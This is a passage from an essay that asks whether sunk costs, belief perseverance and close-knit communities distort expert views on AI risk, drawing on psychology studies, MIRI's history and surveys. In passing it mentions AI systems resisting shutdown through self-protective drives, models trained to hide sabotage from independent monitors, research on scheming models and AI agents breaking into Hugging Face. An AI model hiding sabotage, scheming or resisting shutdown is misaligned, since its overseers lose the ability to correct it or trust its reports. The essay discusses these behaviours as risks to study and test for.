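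Other attempts have had mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, reports partial support for Staw. *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021), an experimental economics study, found that participants reacted differently to bad news when they had made the investment themselves and it had lost money.

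Responsibility is only one proposed cause. Management researchers had suggested many others over 35 years but seldom compared them, so *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) pooled earlier studies to see which theories did best. Another proposed cause is sunk cost, the money, time or effort that people have already spent and cannot get back.

In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked students to imagine running an airline company that could fund a plane undetectable by radar, though a rival had just launched a faster and cheaper one. In one version, the company had already finished 90% of a $10 million project. In the other, it had not started and would be spending its last $1 million of research money. They also sold season tickets to the first 60 buyers at a university theatre, randomly charging each buyer the full $15, $2 less, or $7 less.

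| | Larger past investment | Smaller or none |
|---|---|---|
| Students who would spend the money on the plane | 85% | 17% |
| Average estimate of the plane's chance of financial success | 41% | 34% |
| Theatre tickets used in the first half of the season | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Theatre tickets used in the second half | 2.3 | 2.0 |

The estimates of the plane's success matter most here because, like estimates of AI risk, they are beliefs about the future. Past spending was no reason to think the plane would sell, yet students who read about it put the plane's chance of success seven percentage points higher. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether this optimism led to the willingness to spend or came from it. Seven points is also much smaller than the gap between LeCun's and Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk.

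Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, combined 98 measurements and found clear evidence that sunk costs influence decisions. Their results did not support the idea that familiarity with economic decisions protects people from the effect. This resembles the case of the philosophers who shifted even though they knew the trolley problem well. Older adults were less susceptible than younger ones, which slightly favours veterans. But the effect does not appear everywhere. In a large field experiment in Zambia that Roth and colleagues describe, households that had paid more for a water purifier used it no more than the others.

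### Years instead of money

Veterans have mostly invested time and thought, and the evidence that these produce sunk-cost effects is weaker than the evidence for money. In *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023) set out to replicate an earlier finding that people are less influenced by time they have spent than by money. Bogdanov et al. (2026) describe a debate over whether mental effort produces sunk-cost effects at all, because a series of direct replications of one positive result had failed.

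Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, had people work at a task to earn a lottery, then let them exchange it for a plainly better one. Only 23% kept the lottery they had worked for, and about a third of that was due to people's general tendency to overvalue what they own. Most people will apparently give up something they worked for when offered a better alternative. People who have worked on alignment for years never get such an easy choice, because nobody can show them that a rival view is better in every respect.

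It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. In the theatre study, full-price buyers used more tickets for about six months, and then the difference faded. Roth and colleagues found similar fading in decisions about whether to use something already paid for. The fading was less clear in decisions about continuing a project, and one study they cite found that people invested more at the third decision than at the second. A researcher who publishes another paper or raises another grant each year also keeps adding to the investment, so part of it is always recent. No experiment has followed this kind of repeated investment for a decade.

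People can also have a sensible reason to stay with a project. Someone who has spent fifteen years on alignment may have skills that are useful nowhere else, and so may an engineer. The cost of retraining can justify staying in the job, but not raising or lowering one's estimate of the danger.

### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

In 1975 Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard gave students 25 pairs of suicide notes and asked them to pick the real one in each pair. They told some students they had got 24 right and others that they had got only 10, then admitted that they had assigned the scores at random. Students given the high score still rated their performance and ability higher than students given the low score did. In a second experiment, participants' false impressions of themselves generally disappeared when the researchers also explained how first impressions can survive a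 correction.

Craig Anderson, Lepper and Ross reported a similar effect in 1980 for a belief about the world. Students read about two firefighters, one cautious and one willing to take risks. One group read that the cautious man was the better firefighter, and the other read that he was the worse. The researchers then revealed that they had invented both men, but the first group went on thinking that caution makes a good firefighter, and the second went on thinking that risk-taking does.

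A further experiment in the same paper suggested that such beliefs persist partly because people come up with explanations for them. A student who reads about a successful cautious firefighter may reason that careful people notice a weak floor in time. That explanation is still plausible after she learns that the firefighter is fictional, so the correction does little to weaken her belief. Her mistake is to forget that the other version would have led her to an equally plausible explanation, that brave people make quick rescues.

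Years of explaining one's view could have the same result. An AI veteran may have begun with one argument, built a dozen other explanations for its conclusion, and later found that the argument was weak. The other explanations may still be good. To find out, the veteran would have to ask how easily he could have produced a dozen for the opposite conclusion if he had started with it.

### What happened to cognitive dissonance

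Psychologists have often explained both processes by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. Someone who has given up a career for a cause feels it on hearing that the cause was mistaken, and can relieve it by deciding that the claim is wrong. In the most common laboratory test, researchers have people write an essay for a position they oppose, such as a rise in tuition fees. In theory, those who feel they chose to write it should feel more discomfort than those who had no choice, and their views should shift further towards the essay's position.

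*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this on 4,898 people at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. The earlier experiment it built on had used 30 people and found a very large effect. In the new one, people who felt free to refuse to write the essay ended up with much the same attitudes as people who did not, a serious failure for this test of the theory. But both groups differed from people who had written about something neutral. Arguing for a position seems to make it more attractive even when someone else chose it, perhaps because writers persuade themselves. If so, people who write mainly for one side of the AI dispute have a reason for caution that does not depend on dissonance.

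The most famous real case of dissonance has held up less well. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers before it came. Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken, Stanley Schachter and several paid observers secretly joined the group to study it. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) describes believers who had barely tried to recruit anyone before the date, kept their faith when nothing happened, and then sought converts.

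In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) used newly unsealed papers to argue that most of this is false and that the three psychologists knew it. Martin's followers had recruited eagerly before the prophecy failed. Charles Laughead, her most important follower, sent out announcements that a magazine printed, and the researchers' own notes describe a "vigorous attempt to sell those kids" when five teenage boys visited. The group dissolved soon after the prophecy failed. Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up, and she never defended the prophecy in 24 volumes of later teachings.

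The observers also interfered. Members revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". When the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out, then came back and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin wrote the message that the group's goodness had averted the flood only after he returned. The book treats that message as her own response to the failure.

*Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (SocraticGadfly, 2025) quotes an article in The Debrief noting that not everyone thinks Kelly's work completely overturns the old account. Kelly grants that members acted on the new message for several days, and that Martin and the Laugheads continued to believe in messages from space for years. They dropped the dated prediction but kept the outlook that had produced it. This is still a kind of perseverance, though much less dramatic than the one in the book.

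The case of Martin's followers therefore shouldn't be used as proof that believers respond to failure by believing harder, including in comparisons with AI pessimists. Kelly also argues that researchers overestimate how often religious groups survive a failed prophecy, because surviving groups are easier to find than dissolved ones. He says that two of the five groups listed as survivors in one influential review had broken up immediately.

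### Arguments from before deep learning

Critics also accuse the pessimists, more specifically, of persevering in old beliefs. Nuño, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, observes that MIRI and others began their work in the 2000s, when few people expected AI to look like today's neural networks. He thinks the arguments he absorbed were based on two models of AI. One was AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that weighs every explanation a computer could generate for what it observes, then takes the action with the best expected result. The other was a much stronger version of Eurisko, an early program that revised its own rules of thumb.

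Nuño thinks imagining such machines is a good way to identify things that could go wrong, but it doesn't show that they will. A stronger Eurisko might well have alien values, want to dominate the world, improve itself and plan a betrayal with great skill. He doubts that near-term systems based on deep learning would do all of this by default. He thinks some of the old worries carry over but is unsure which, and this is partly why he puts the chance of doom by 2070 at around 10%. He admits he may be arguing against a worldview from 2016 to 2019 that nobody holds any longer.

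Pessimists reply that the argument never depended on the design. In 2008, several years before deep learning took over the field, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that certain drives, including self-protection, would appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. The argument about shutdown likewise depends only on a system having a goal and the ability to pursue it.

However, the reply supports only one part of the case for doom, the claim that a very capable system with the wrong goals would be dangerous. A pessimist must also show that companies will build systems with the wrong goals, and that depends a great deal on the method they use. If programmers had to write out a goal by hand, they might write it badly. With a trained network, the worry is that training will produce a goal other than the intended one, and that nobody will understand the network well enough to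 notice.

So the conclusion stayed the same while one of its main supports changed. The new support may be sound, since the agent that learned to go to a fixed spot instead of collecting the coin acquired the wrong goal in this way. But language models also follow everyday instructions sensibly, which a machine with a badly written goal might never have done. Pessimists can fairly answer that understanding what people want is different from caring about it, but that answer implies one way of failing has become less likely. Unless another way has become more likely by the same amount, the overall estimate should have changed. A pessimist who gave 95% before deep learning and gives 95% now needs to explain why the two changes cancelled out.

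### MIRI's failed programme

MIRI's history is a test of escalating commitment. In 2017 it began new research directions and kept most of them private. In December 2020 it announced that this work had largely failed and that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. In January 2024 it said it would put policy work and public communication ahead of technical research, because it thought the field was very unlikely to solve alignment in time.

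Students in Staw's experiment gave more money to the division they had chosen after it did badly. MIRI, by contrast, gave up its main programme, told its supporters that the work had failed, and moved to different work. This counts against the simplest version of the entrenchment charge, in which veterans keep funding a method because they chose it.

MIRI's leaders still conclude that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, and have since defended that view in a book. They arguably treated the programme's failure as further evidence for it. A researcher might initially give alignment a 50% chance of being solvable in time, and give the programme a 30% chance of success if alignment is solvable and none if it isn't. When the programme fails, the researcher should lower the 50% to about 41%. If the programme had only a 5% chance of success in the solvable case, the figure should fall to about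 49%. One failure by a small institute therefore justifies only a little extra pessimism, and anything more needs other arguments.

The conclusion may also have made the failure easier to accept, since a team has no reason to be ashamed of not solving a problem that nobody could solve in time. An institute that exists to warn about AI also has far more invested in the danger being real than in any one line of mathematics. MIRI's willingness to drop a method is therefore weak evidence that it would drop the conclusion, though neither point shows that it is wrong.

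### A disappointing half-year

In late 2025 a journalist asked 20 people who study or promote AI safety whether recent setbacks had changed their minds. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which introduces the interviews, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many users that August after enormous publicity, and that people were talking about an AI bubble. David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI czar, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, said that the notion of imminent AGI was "effectively proven wrong".

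The interviewees, who included Hinton and Bengio, still thought AGI possible and extremely dangerous. Most said they expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year earlier. "Thank God we have more time," said the AI researcher Jeffrey Ladish. Stuart Russell said the case had never depended on AGI being close and "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, pointed out that most experts had once thought AGI was many decades away and now thought it was between a few years and 20 years away. She thought the problem would be urgent even if AGI were 30 years away.

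Slower progress should have led them to push back their AGI dates, and it did. Whether it should also have changed their estimates of the danger depends on how the danger relates to timing. Someone might put the risk at 60% if AGI arrives within five years and 30% if it arrives later, because people will have had more time to prepare. If she thinks the two are equally likely, her overall risk estimate is 45%. If disappointing models then lower her chance of early AGI from 50% to 35%, her overall estimate falls to 40.5%. She should become slightly less worried, unless something else got worse in the meantime. Several interviewees thought AI policy had.

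A buggy product launch was also poor evidence about whether people could control a superintelligence. Better evidence would have been a reliable way to detect hidden goals, or a series of more capable models that behaved well in situations they weren't trained for. Russell's remark is harder to assess. If the case was never about imminence, then short timelines never supported it either. Anyone who became more alarmed when ChatGPT appeared should therefore have become somewhat less alarmed when progress seemed to slow.

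The interviews also have the weakness that Kelly finds in studies of religious groups. The journalist sought out some of the movement's biggest names, and anyone who had stopped worrying about AI in 2025 was much less likely to be interviewed.

### What optimists have invested

Sacks and Krishnan overreacted to the same evidence from the other side of the debate. One disappointing model can't prove that AGI is far away, and by the following summer AI agents had broken into Hugging Face. Both men were technology investors before they joined the government, and such people tend to lose money when governments restrict AI. Neither their background nor Soares' empty retirement account shows who is right.

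Escalation of commitment is a risk wherever people would have to admit that the course they chose was a bad one. A researcher who spent 30 years on neural networks would have to admit that his life's work had put people in danger. A company's founders would have to tell investors that the product they funded should not exist. Many employees hold shares whose value depends on selling more capable models each year. A pessimist who turns out to be wrong loses reputation and perhaps a salary, but an AI company that decides its main product is too dangerous to sell could lose almost all its business.

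Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who hoped to use sunk costs to his advantage by getting more plants under construction before opponents noticed. With a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground, he said, "no one in their right mind will stop us". AI companies have since spent heavily on data centres without knowing whether the demand will exist. Once a data centre is built, running it may well make financial sense, because the owner needs to cover only the remaining costs. But the money already spent on it is not evidence that the models it runs will be safe.

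Stakes of this kind do not fully determine what people believe, since some staff of AI companies are worried about AI even though their interests give them reason to be calm. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The letter listed among the technology's risks a loss of control over AI systems that could end in human extinction, and said that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight.

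People who speak against their own financial interest deserve more attention than people who speak for it, so this is real but limited evidence that the danger is not just a story told by outsiders with a cause. Thirteen signatories is a tiny number compared with the two companies' staff, and most of them had already left. Several may also have been worried before they joined, since some people join AI companies because they are concerned about safety. But the signatories have experience inside the companies that build the systems, which most veterans of conceptual work lack.

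### Telling steadiness from commitment

The airline experiment suggests one way to tell whether past investment is keeping a veteran from changing her view. Arkes and Blumer tested the effect of past investment by giving nearly the same decision to people who had not made it. Researchers could likewise give today's evidence about AI to capable people who have no published position, no job in the field and no shares, and ask them to estimate the risk. If their estimates were close to the veteran's, her past investment would probably not be the reason she holds hers. If they weren't, she could still claim an insight that the others lacked, but she would have to say which evidence they were misreading.

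The parts of a view that change also help show whether it is entrenched. The interviewees moved their timelines and MIRI dropped its research programme, so neither was completely fixed. An optimist is similarly flexible if he admits that AI has progressed faster than he expected but still thinks people can control it. It is more worrying when someone dismisses evidence against his view as irrelevant but accepts evidence for it as confirmation. If failing a safety test would have been evidence that AI is dangerous, passing it must be at least slight evidence that AI is safe.

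The clearest sign is a statement made in advance, with a date and numbers. Suppose a pessimist gives a 90% chance to the claim that people would fail to control a superintelligence, and an optimist gives it 10%. They agree on a test for the end of 2028, in which a company trains models to hide sabotage and independent teams try to catch it. Both say the teams have a 20% chance of catching nearly all the sabotage if the claim is true, and a 60% chance if it is false.

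| | Before the test | Teams catch nearly all of it | Teams fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 90% | 75% | 95% |
| Optimist | 10% | 4% | 18% |

A pessimist who stayed at 90% after a good result, or an optimist who stayed at 10% after a bad one, would be ignoring their own figures. A pessimist who came down to 75% might still look stubborn to the optimist, but she would have moved exactly as far as they had agreed.

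## How a close community shapes its members' beliefs

Most people don't work out estimates like these alone. They hear colleagues' figures over lunch, read the same essays and pick up a sense of which critics are worth answering. This happens in every research group, and it often makes the members better informed. But a close community can also make an idea seem better supported than it is, even if nobody in it lies or reasons badly.

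### Missing voices and distrusted voices

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two ways a group can lose touch with outside opinion. In an epistemic bubble, members don't hear certain views because nobody around them holds them. In an echo chamber, members may hear those views often, but they have learned to distrust the people who hold them.

The difference matters because the remedies differ. A student who has only met pessimists may change her mind after an afternoon with an optimist who argues well. If she is in an echo chamber, the same conversation may have no effect, or it may backfire. For example, if her friends have told her that outsiders will call her paranoid and the optimist does, her friends will seem perceptive.

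Each side of the AI dispute offers reasons to distrust the other. Yudkowsky wrote that accomplished people from other fields cannot tell good alignment work from bad, and LeCun says that many people in AI safety have an agenda. Anyone who accepts one of these claims will discount the other side before hearing its arguments. Distrust is sometimes justified, as when doctors distrust people who sell cancer cures by post, but it is a mistake when the only reason for it is the disagreement itself. If people take an engineer's rejection of an argument as proof that she hasn't understood it, no rejection can count against the argument.

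Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, describe the same habit in a related dispute, between people who fear an AI catastrophe and people who study harms that AI already does, such as biased hiring decisions. Some who study present harms have called the fear of extinction pseudo-religious, and some who fear catastrophe have dismissed the other group's concerns as "pet issues" or as arguments about status. The paper stresses that these two camps are stereotypes and that many people fit neither. It also says that the two communities have often had little real contact, so part of the division may simply come from people talking mostly within their own group.

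*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky and says that effective altruism has heavily influenced the field. Its network analysis of more than 6,000 papers found that AI safety and AI ethics were largely separate, with fragile links between them. This kind of analysis can show that two groups are separate, but not whether they are unaware of each other or have dismissed each other.

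### One judgment that looks like ten

Suppose ten researchers who eat lunch together all put the chance of catastrophe at 40%. Two of them reached that figure by studying the question separately, and the other eight adopted it because they trust those two. A visitor who doesn't know this may think she has heard ten independent judgments instead of two.

Suppose someone starts with a 10% estimate that the danger from AI is real, or odds of 1 to 9, and that a careful person is twice as likely to arrive at a high estimate if the danger is real as if it isn't. Ten high estimates reached independently would double her odds ten times, to 1,024 to 9, or about 99%. Two would raise her odds to only 4 to 9, or about 31%.

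The eight acted reasonably, since nobody can check everything and adopting a better-informed colleague's estimate usually works better than guessing. The mistake is to count their copied estimates as independent evidence, and even the two original judges can make it. If one of them forgets where the eight got their figure and treats them as eight new judgments, her odds rise from 2:3 to 512:3, or from 40% to over 99%, though she has learned nothing about AI. Real people don't do this calculation, but most grow more confident when everyone around them agrees.

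A group can limit the damage if its members give two estimates, one from their own reasoning and one that takes other people's views into account. Only the first should count as separate evidence. Euan McLean asked for something like the first when he interviewed 17 safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), telling them to answer from their own model of the world and avoid deferring to others. But this can't undo ten years of shared conversation, and someone may sincerely report a view she absorbed from a friend as her own.

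The same arithmetic applies to a university department where everyone repeats a famous professor's assurance that AI is harmless.

### Shared houses, offices and funders

Many of the people who worry most about AI belong to two overlapping movements, effective altruism and the rationalist community, which gathers on LessWrong to discuss how to reason better. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings, including a very long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, with drawing them into the field.

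The field is concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where some researchers live with, date and spend time online with almost no one but each other. Much of the field's money also comes from a small circle. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into groups concerned with transformative AI since January 2024. It is also the main funder of Transformer, so this criticism comes partly from within the circle.

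To join the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, a researcher must win the trust of existing members, for instance by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. A job in alignment isn't enough. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, found that safety researchers outside universities tended to give three reasons for not publishing in the usual machine learning venues: they didn't know how to write such papers, they were too busy, and everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. The last reason suggests that these researchers were in a bubble and content to stay there.

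The community's closeness causes some problems that outsiders can see. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the rush into one branch of the subject was misguided and reflected the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and the grant-makers associated with them. If he is right, a few people's opinions influenced many researchers' careers. Another group of researchers has compared studies of scheming AI to attempts fifty years ago to teach language to apes, in which scientists who hoped for a result read too much into the animals' behaviour. They point out that a small group of people, who often write together, produces most of the papers that report scheming.

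But researchers in this field also have practical reasons to stick together. Alex Altair, who recently vetted applicants for a new research team, said it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than a stranger from the internet. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, by which time newer models are out. Other fields mix work and private life too. Academics marry one another so often that they have a name, the "two-body problem", for the difficulty of finding two jobs in one place. Specialists in any science talk mostly to each other. But researchers in other sciences usually have to submit their work to reviewers who are not their friends, and much of AI safety has given that up for speed.

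### A study of the community from outside

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton set out to explain how this community keeps itself going. Their paper, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), examines four of its activities: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Ahmed said in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that they started from the FTX Future Fund, cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's charity, and looked at who did the work. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes their method as ethnography, the close observation of how a group lives and works.

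They concluded that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, chooses a career to reduce the risks from AI, takes a job building language models, and spends her evenings reading safety research on the forums. Her friends, career advice and most of her evidence come from the same community. If she came to doubt the evidence, she might feel that she was putting her friendships and source of advice at risk, and she would also have years of her own effort at stake.

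Ahmed told Overthink that members tended to come from a few subjects, such as computer science, mathematics, philosophy and physics, and that they shared a small canon of books. They posted research on forums without peer review, and others built on it very quickly. An error in an early post could therefore spread far before an outsider looked at it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* concludes from the study that the community risks monoculture and relies heavily on trust and reputation, and proposes requiring researchers to publish their materials so that strangers can check them.

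The study describes one community and explicitly leaves similar ones aside, so it can't show that AI safety is more closed than, say, climate science. Explaining how a belief spreads also doesn't show that the belief is false. Ahmed is also a critic, who spoke on the podcast about how quickly institutions "fell for this hype".

Her paper appeared in a special issue of the journal First Monday on AI and power. Jenna Burrell, one of the editors, told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she had gathered papers that were struggling to find a publisher and that the contributors had helped to review one another's work. In her own community, she said, "optimism has become a dirty word". So these critics had some of the habits of the close community they studied, which doesn't make either group's observations wrong.

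The collapse of FTX in late 2022 is weak evidence that the community has a special blind spot, although it is sometimes held against the community's judgment. The economist Tyler Cowen remarked that hardly anyone associated with the Future Fund, which paid people to think about threats to humanity, saw the threat to the fund. But professional investors with far more money at stake missed it too. The collapse does show that regularly thinking about catastrophe doesn't protect people from trusting the wrong person.

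### Camps, workshops and moving to California

Nuño, the Samotsvety forecaster who doubts that the older arguments fit deep learning, took part in ESPR, a rationality camp for young people that the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) organised until 2019. CFAR also ran workshops for adults on how to think better. Nuño believes that taking people out of their normal lives for long stretches makes them more receptive to strange ideas, whether right or wrong, and he was alarmed at how much the camp did this. He thinks some people around CFAR went to great lengths to convince others that AI was important.

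He quotes a harsher charge from a co-founder of CFAR who had since left. According to the co-founder, the workshops were really meant to impress people, with a usually hidden aim of making them afraid of AI in a particular way and perhaps recruiting them to projects like MIRI's. The staff sometimes asked whether the workshops were worth running, but the question never affected what they did. In 2016 CFAR openly declared that its purpose was existential risk, which the co-founder saw as a failed step towards honesty.

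An ESPR instructor replied that the camp separated from CFAR after 2019 and had been trying to reduce these effects. Nuño agrees that the difference is important, and says that he had little contact with similar programmes and doesn't necessarily expect his experience to generalise.

These recollections come from two people who became disillusioned, and people who enjoyed a workshop and went home have less reason to write about it. Other first-hand accounts fit the story less well. The writer in Finland finished a safety course with no firm view, and Raemon took years to accept the case. Nuño himself ended up at around 10%, while someone he met at a social event gave 96%. So these programmes don't reliably produce conviction, at least among people who write about them afterwards.

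*Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* raises a worry about the university clubs, retreats and workshops that multiplied in 2022 and 2023. Many of the people who run them are not experts in AI or in safety. Their goal is to bring in people who will help, so they have less incentive to ask whether the arguments they use are sound. A student could pick up the conclusion at a weekend retreat from someone who picked it up at an earlier one, so a group that agrees may include few people who reached the conclusion independently.

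Nuño also noticed that people who move to the Bay Area often come to see AI as more dangerous. He suspects that leaders of the movement there treat belief in high risk and short timelines as a mark of rationality, which gives newcomers a reason to be persuaded. Some forecasters estimate the risk by splitting it into steps and multiplying the probabilities, which tends to give lower figures. Soares has argued that this method is biased. Nuño felt a similar pressure from people around him to accept this and move on, but he wanted to give some weight both to that possibility and to the possibility that disaster really does require several things to go wrong. Newcomers to such a group may hear that an approach "has been debunked" long before they read the argument against it.

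### What a newcomer might learn there

Nuño doesn't count how many people moved or by how much their estimates rose, and an innocent explanation for what he saw is that people in the Bay Area may know more. McLean began his interviews because many ideas about AI risk "exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations" at AI companies and shared offices. The companies have also restricted what their staff may publish, according to Transformer, and they keep their best models to themselves. Someone who makes friends there may hear about results that nobody in Finland can read. The advantage is uneven, since some company employees say they have little more access to models than academics do.

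Suppose two people move into the same house in Berkeley, one who works on unreleased models and one who keeps the accounts of a bicycle shop. If both become much more worried about AI risk over the next year, and by about the same amount, living in the house is a more likely cause than working on the models. The accountant may hear secrets at dinner, but she should then be able to say what kind of thing she learned, even if she can't give details. Once a company releases a model, private information about it matters less, because outsiders can see for themselves what it does. Their estimates should then start to catch up with the insiders'.

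Superforecasters have moved toward the specialists' expectations about the pace of AI progress as new models appeared, which suggests that people close to the work knew something others didn't, or at least read the trend better. Private information seems less likely to settle whether people can control a superintelligence, because nobody, in Berkeley or elsewhere, has built one.

Real information should sometimes be good news. For example, a newcomer may learn that a method of supervising AI works better than anyone has announced. If nearly everyone who moves to join the community becomes more worried, a person about to move can predict that she probably will too. Her estimate of the risk today should equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, so she should either become more worried before she moves or distrust the change when it comes.

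### Disagreement inside the field

McLean expected his interviewees to hold more uniform views than they did. He spoke to them between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted, at least to some degree, the standard story in which an AI with the wrong goals seizes control, and two explicitly rejected it. Others were more worried about misuse, extreme inequality, or people losing their influence little by little. Seven thought the first human-level AI would closely resemble today's language models, while four thought it would be quite different. (Not every topic came up with every person, so silence doesn't mean disagreement.)

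McLean also asked what mistakes the field had made. Common answers were that it relied too much on theory, was too insular, put people off with extreme views, and lacked independent thought. Many interviewees criticised MIRI. He had approached some of its staff, but none were available, so the interviews don't include their views.

A commenter on *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, the LessWrong version of the interviews, thought the list read like two halves of a field complaining about each other, with one half wanting the field to be less theoretical, less insular and less extreme, and the other wanting more independence from the leading AI companies and more attention to policy. In the same discussion, a reader objected that most of the 17 interviewees worked for AI companies or belonged to Open Philanthropy's circle, where people tend to be more hopeful than at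 MIRI. If so, the field's range of opinion is wider than the interviews suggest.

People in a community that enforced one opinion would not talk like this to an interviewer. But everyone McLean asked was already at least partly convinced that AI is an existential risk, so they were disagreeing about a question most people never reach. Each half could also be deferring to its own leaders, in which case 17 people's opinions might reflect rather fewer independent judgments.

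The community gives space to its critics. The Effective Altruism Forum's page on *AI safety* lists further reading against the case for AI risk, including a long set of counterarguments by Katja Grace. LessWrong carried Noosphere89's argument that selection undermines what people can learn from arguments, and Valentine's proposal to reconsider, in 2028, the whole focus on doom. This is good evidence against a bubble, because members can hardly avoid opposing arguments, but weaker evidence against an echo chamber, where people may read every critic and believe none of them. Stronger evidence against an echo chamber would be a case where an outside critic changed many members' minds.

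Much of the fiercest criticism comes from people who are more worried than those they criticise. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) opens by calling the company's plan deeply flawed, but also raises several points in its defence. LessWrong's readers received the post well. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company looks great to someone who thinks the problems are difficult but within reach of its methods, and that things look grim to someone who thinks they are much harder than that. These writers have read much of the same material but still differ over how hard the problem is, so their community has evidently not settled that question for them.

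### University departments

Machine learning researchers form communities too. Of the academics in Field's survey, 70% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, as one would expect in a bubble, since the idea is basic to arguments for AI risk. Opinions also differed sharply by workplace. Asked how much they agreed, on a five-point scale, that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Only about ten safety researchers took part, however. People also choose workplaces that suit their views, so the gap may have little to do with what they heard after joining.

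Many academics distrusted alignment research as well as being ignorant of it. Krueger told Transformer that until recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. Attitudes changed within a few years. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic", and applications to MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. Better evidence may explain the change, and so may money. In a paper about the vogue for interpretability, Saphra and a co-author joked that "there is free pizza", that students need advisers and that funders need people to fund.

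Researchers who criticise the AI industry say that computing has its own limits on what people can publish. Jacob Metcalf, the other editor of the First Monday issue, told Hendrix that reviewers had objected to several of its papers for being too negative about the community. He and Burrell had sought out papers with this problem, so their collection can't show how common it is. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024) cites the anthropologist Diana Forsythe's earlier finding that AI researchers tended to count technical expertise as knowledge and leave out social knowledge. An engineer with that habit may judge very well whether an off switch works but give little thought to whether people would be too afraid to use it.

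### Inside an AI company

Companies can shape their employees' views more directly, because they decide what gets published. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff searched research papers for unflattering implications. He said this affected which projects people were willing to start. A former OpenAI researcher said the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. An employee who reads everything her colleagues publish will then see a higher proportion of good news than they found, even if she is fair-minded.

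AI insiders are not all optimistic. The writer Jasmine Sun, who goes to Silicon Valley's AI parties and conferences and interviews people there off the record, told Qureshi that many insiders expect mass unemployment and some think their technology might kill everyone, but they are building it anyway. Surveys of AI experts more broadly find more optimism. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center described to Wiblin a "night and day" gap between the optimism of AI insiders and the worries of the American public. Colleagues at the same company can also disagree. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports tension at Anthropic between effective altruists and people looking forward to its stock market listing, and a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it.

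Anthropic has measured how far its staff's expectations about AI differ from the public's in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026). According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 1,334 employees and 10,980 US adults answered mostly the same questions in August 2026.

| | Anthropic staff who responded | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
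| Say AI cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | Over half | 5% of workers |
| Average share of their own working time they expect AI to cover by 2030 | 75% | 28% among workers |

Yet staff and the public largely agreed on what AI could already do. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The researchers conclude that the groups differ in their experience of AI, not in their theories of the labour market.

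The staff certainly have more of that experience. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Someone who has watched this happen over a year or two has good reason to expect more of it.

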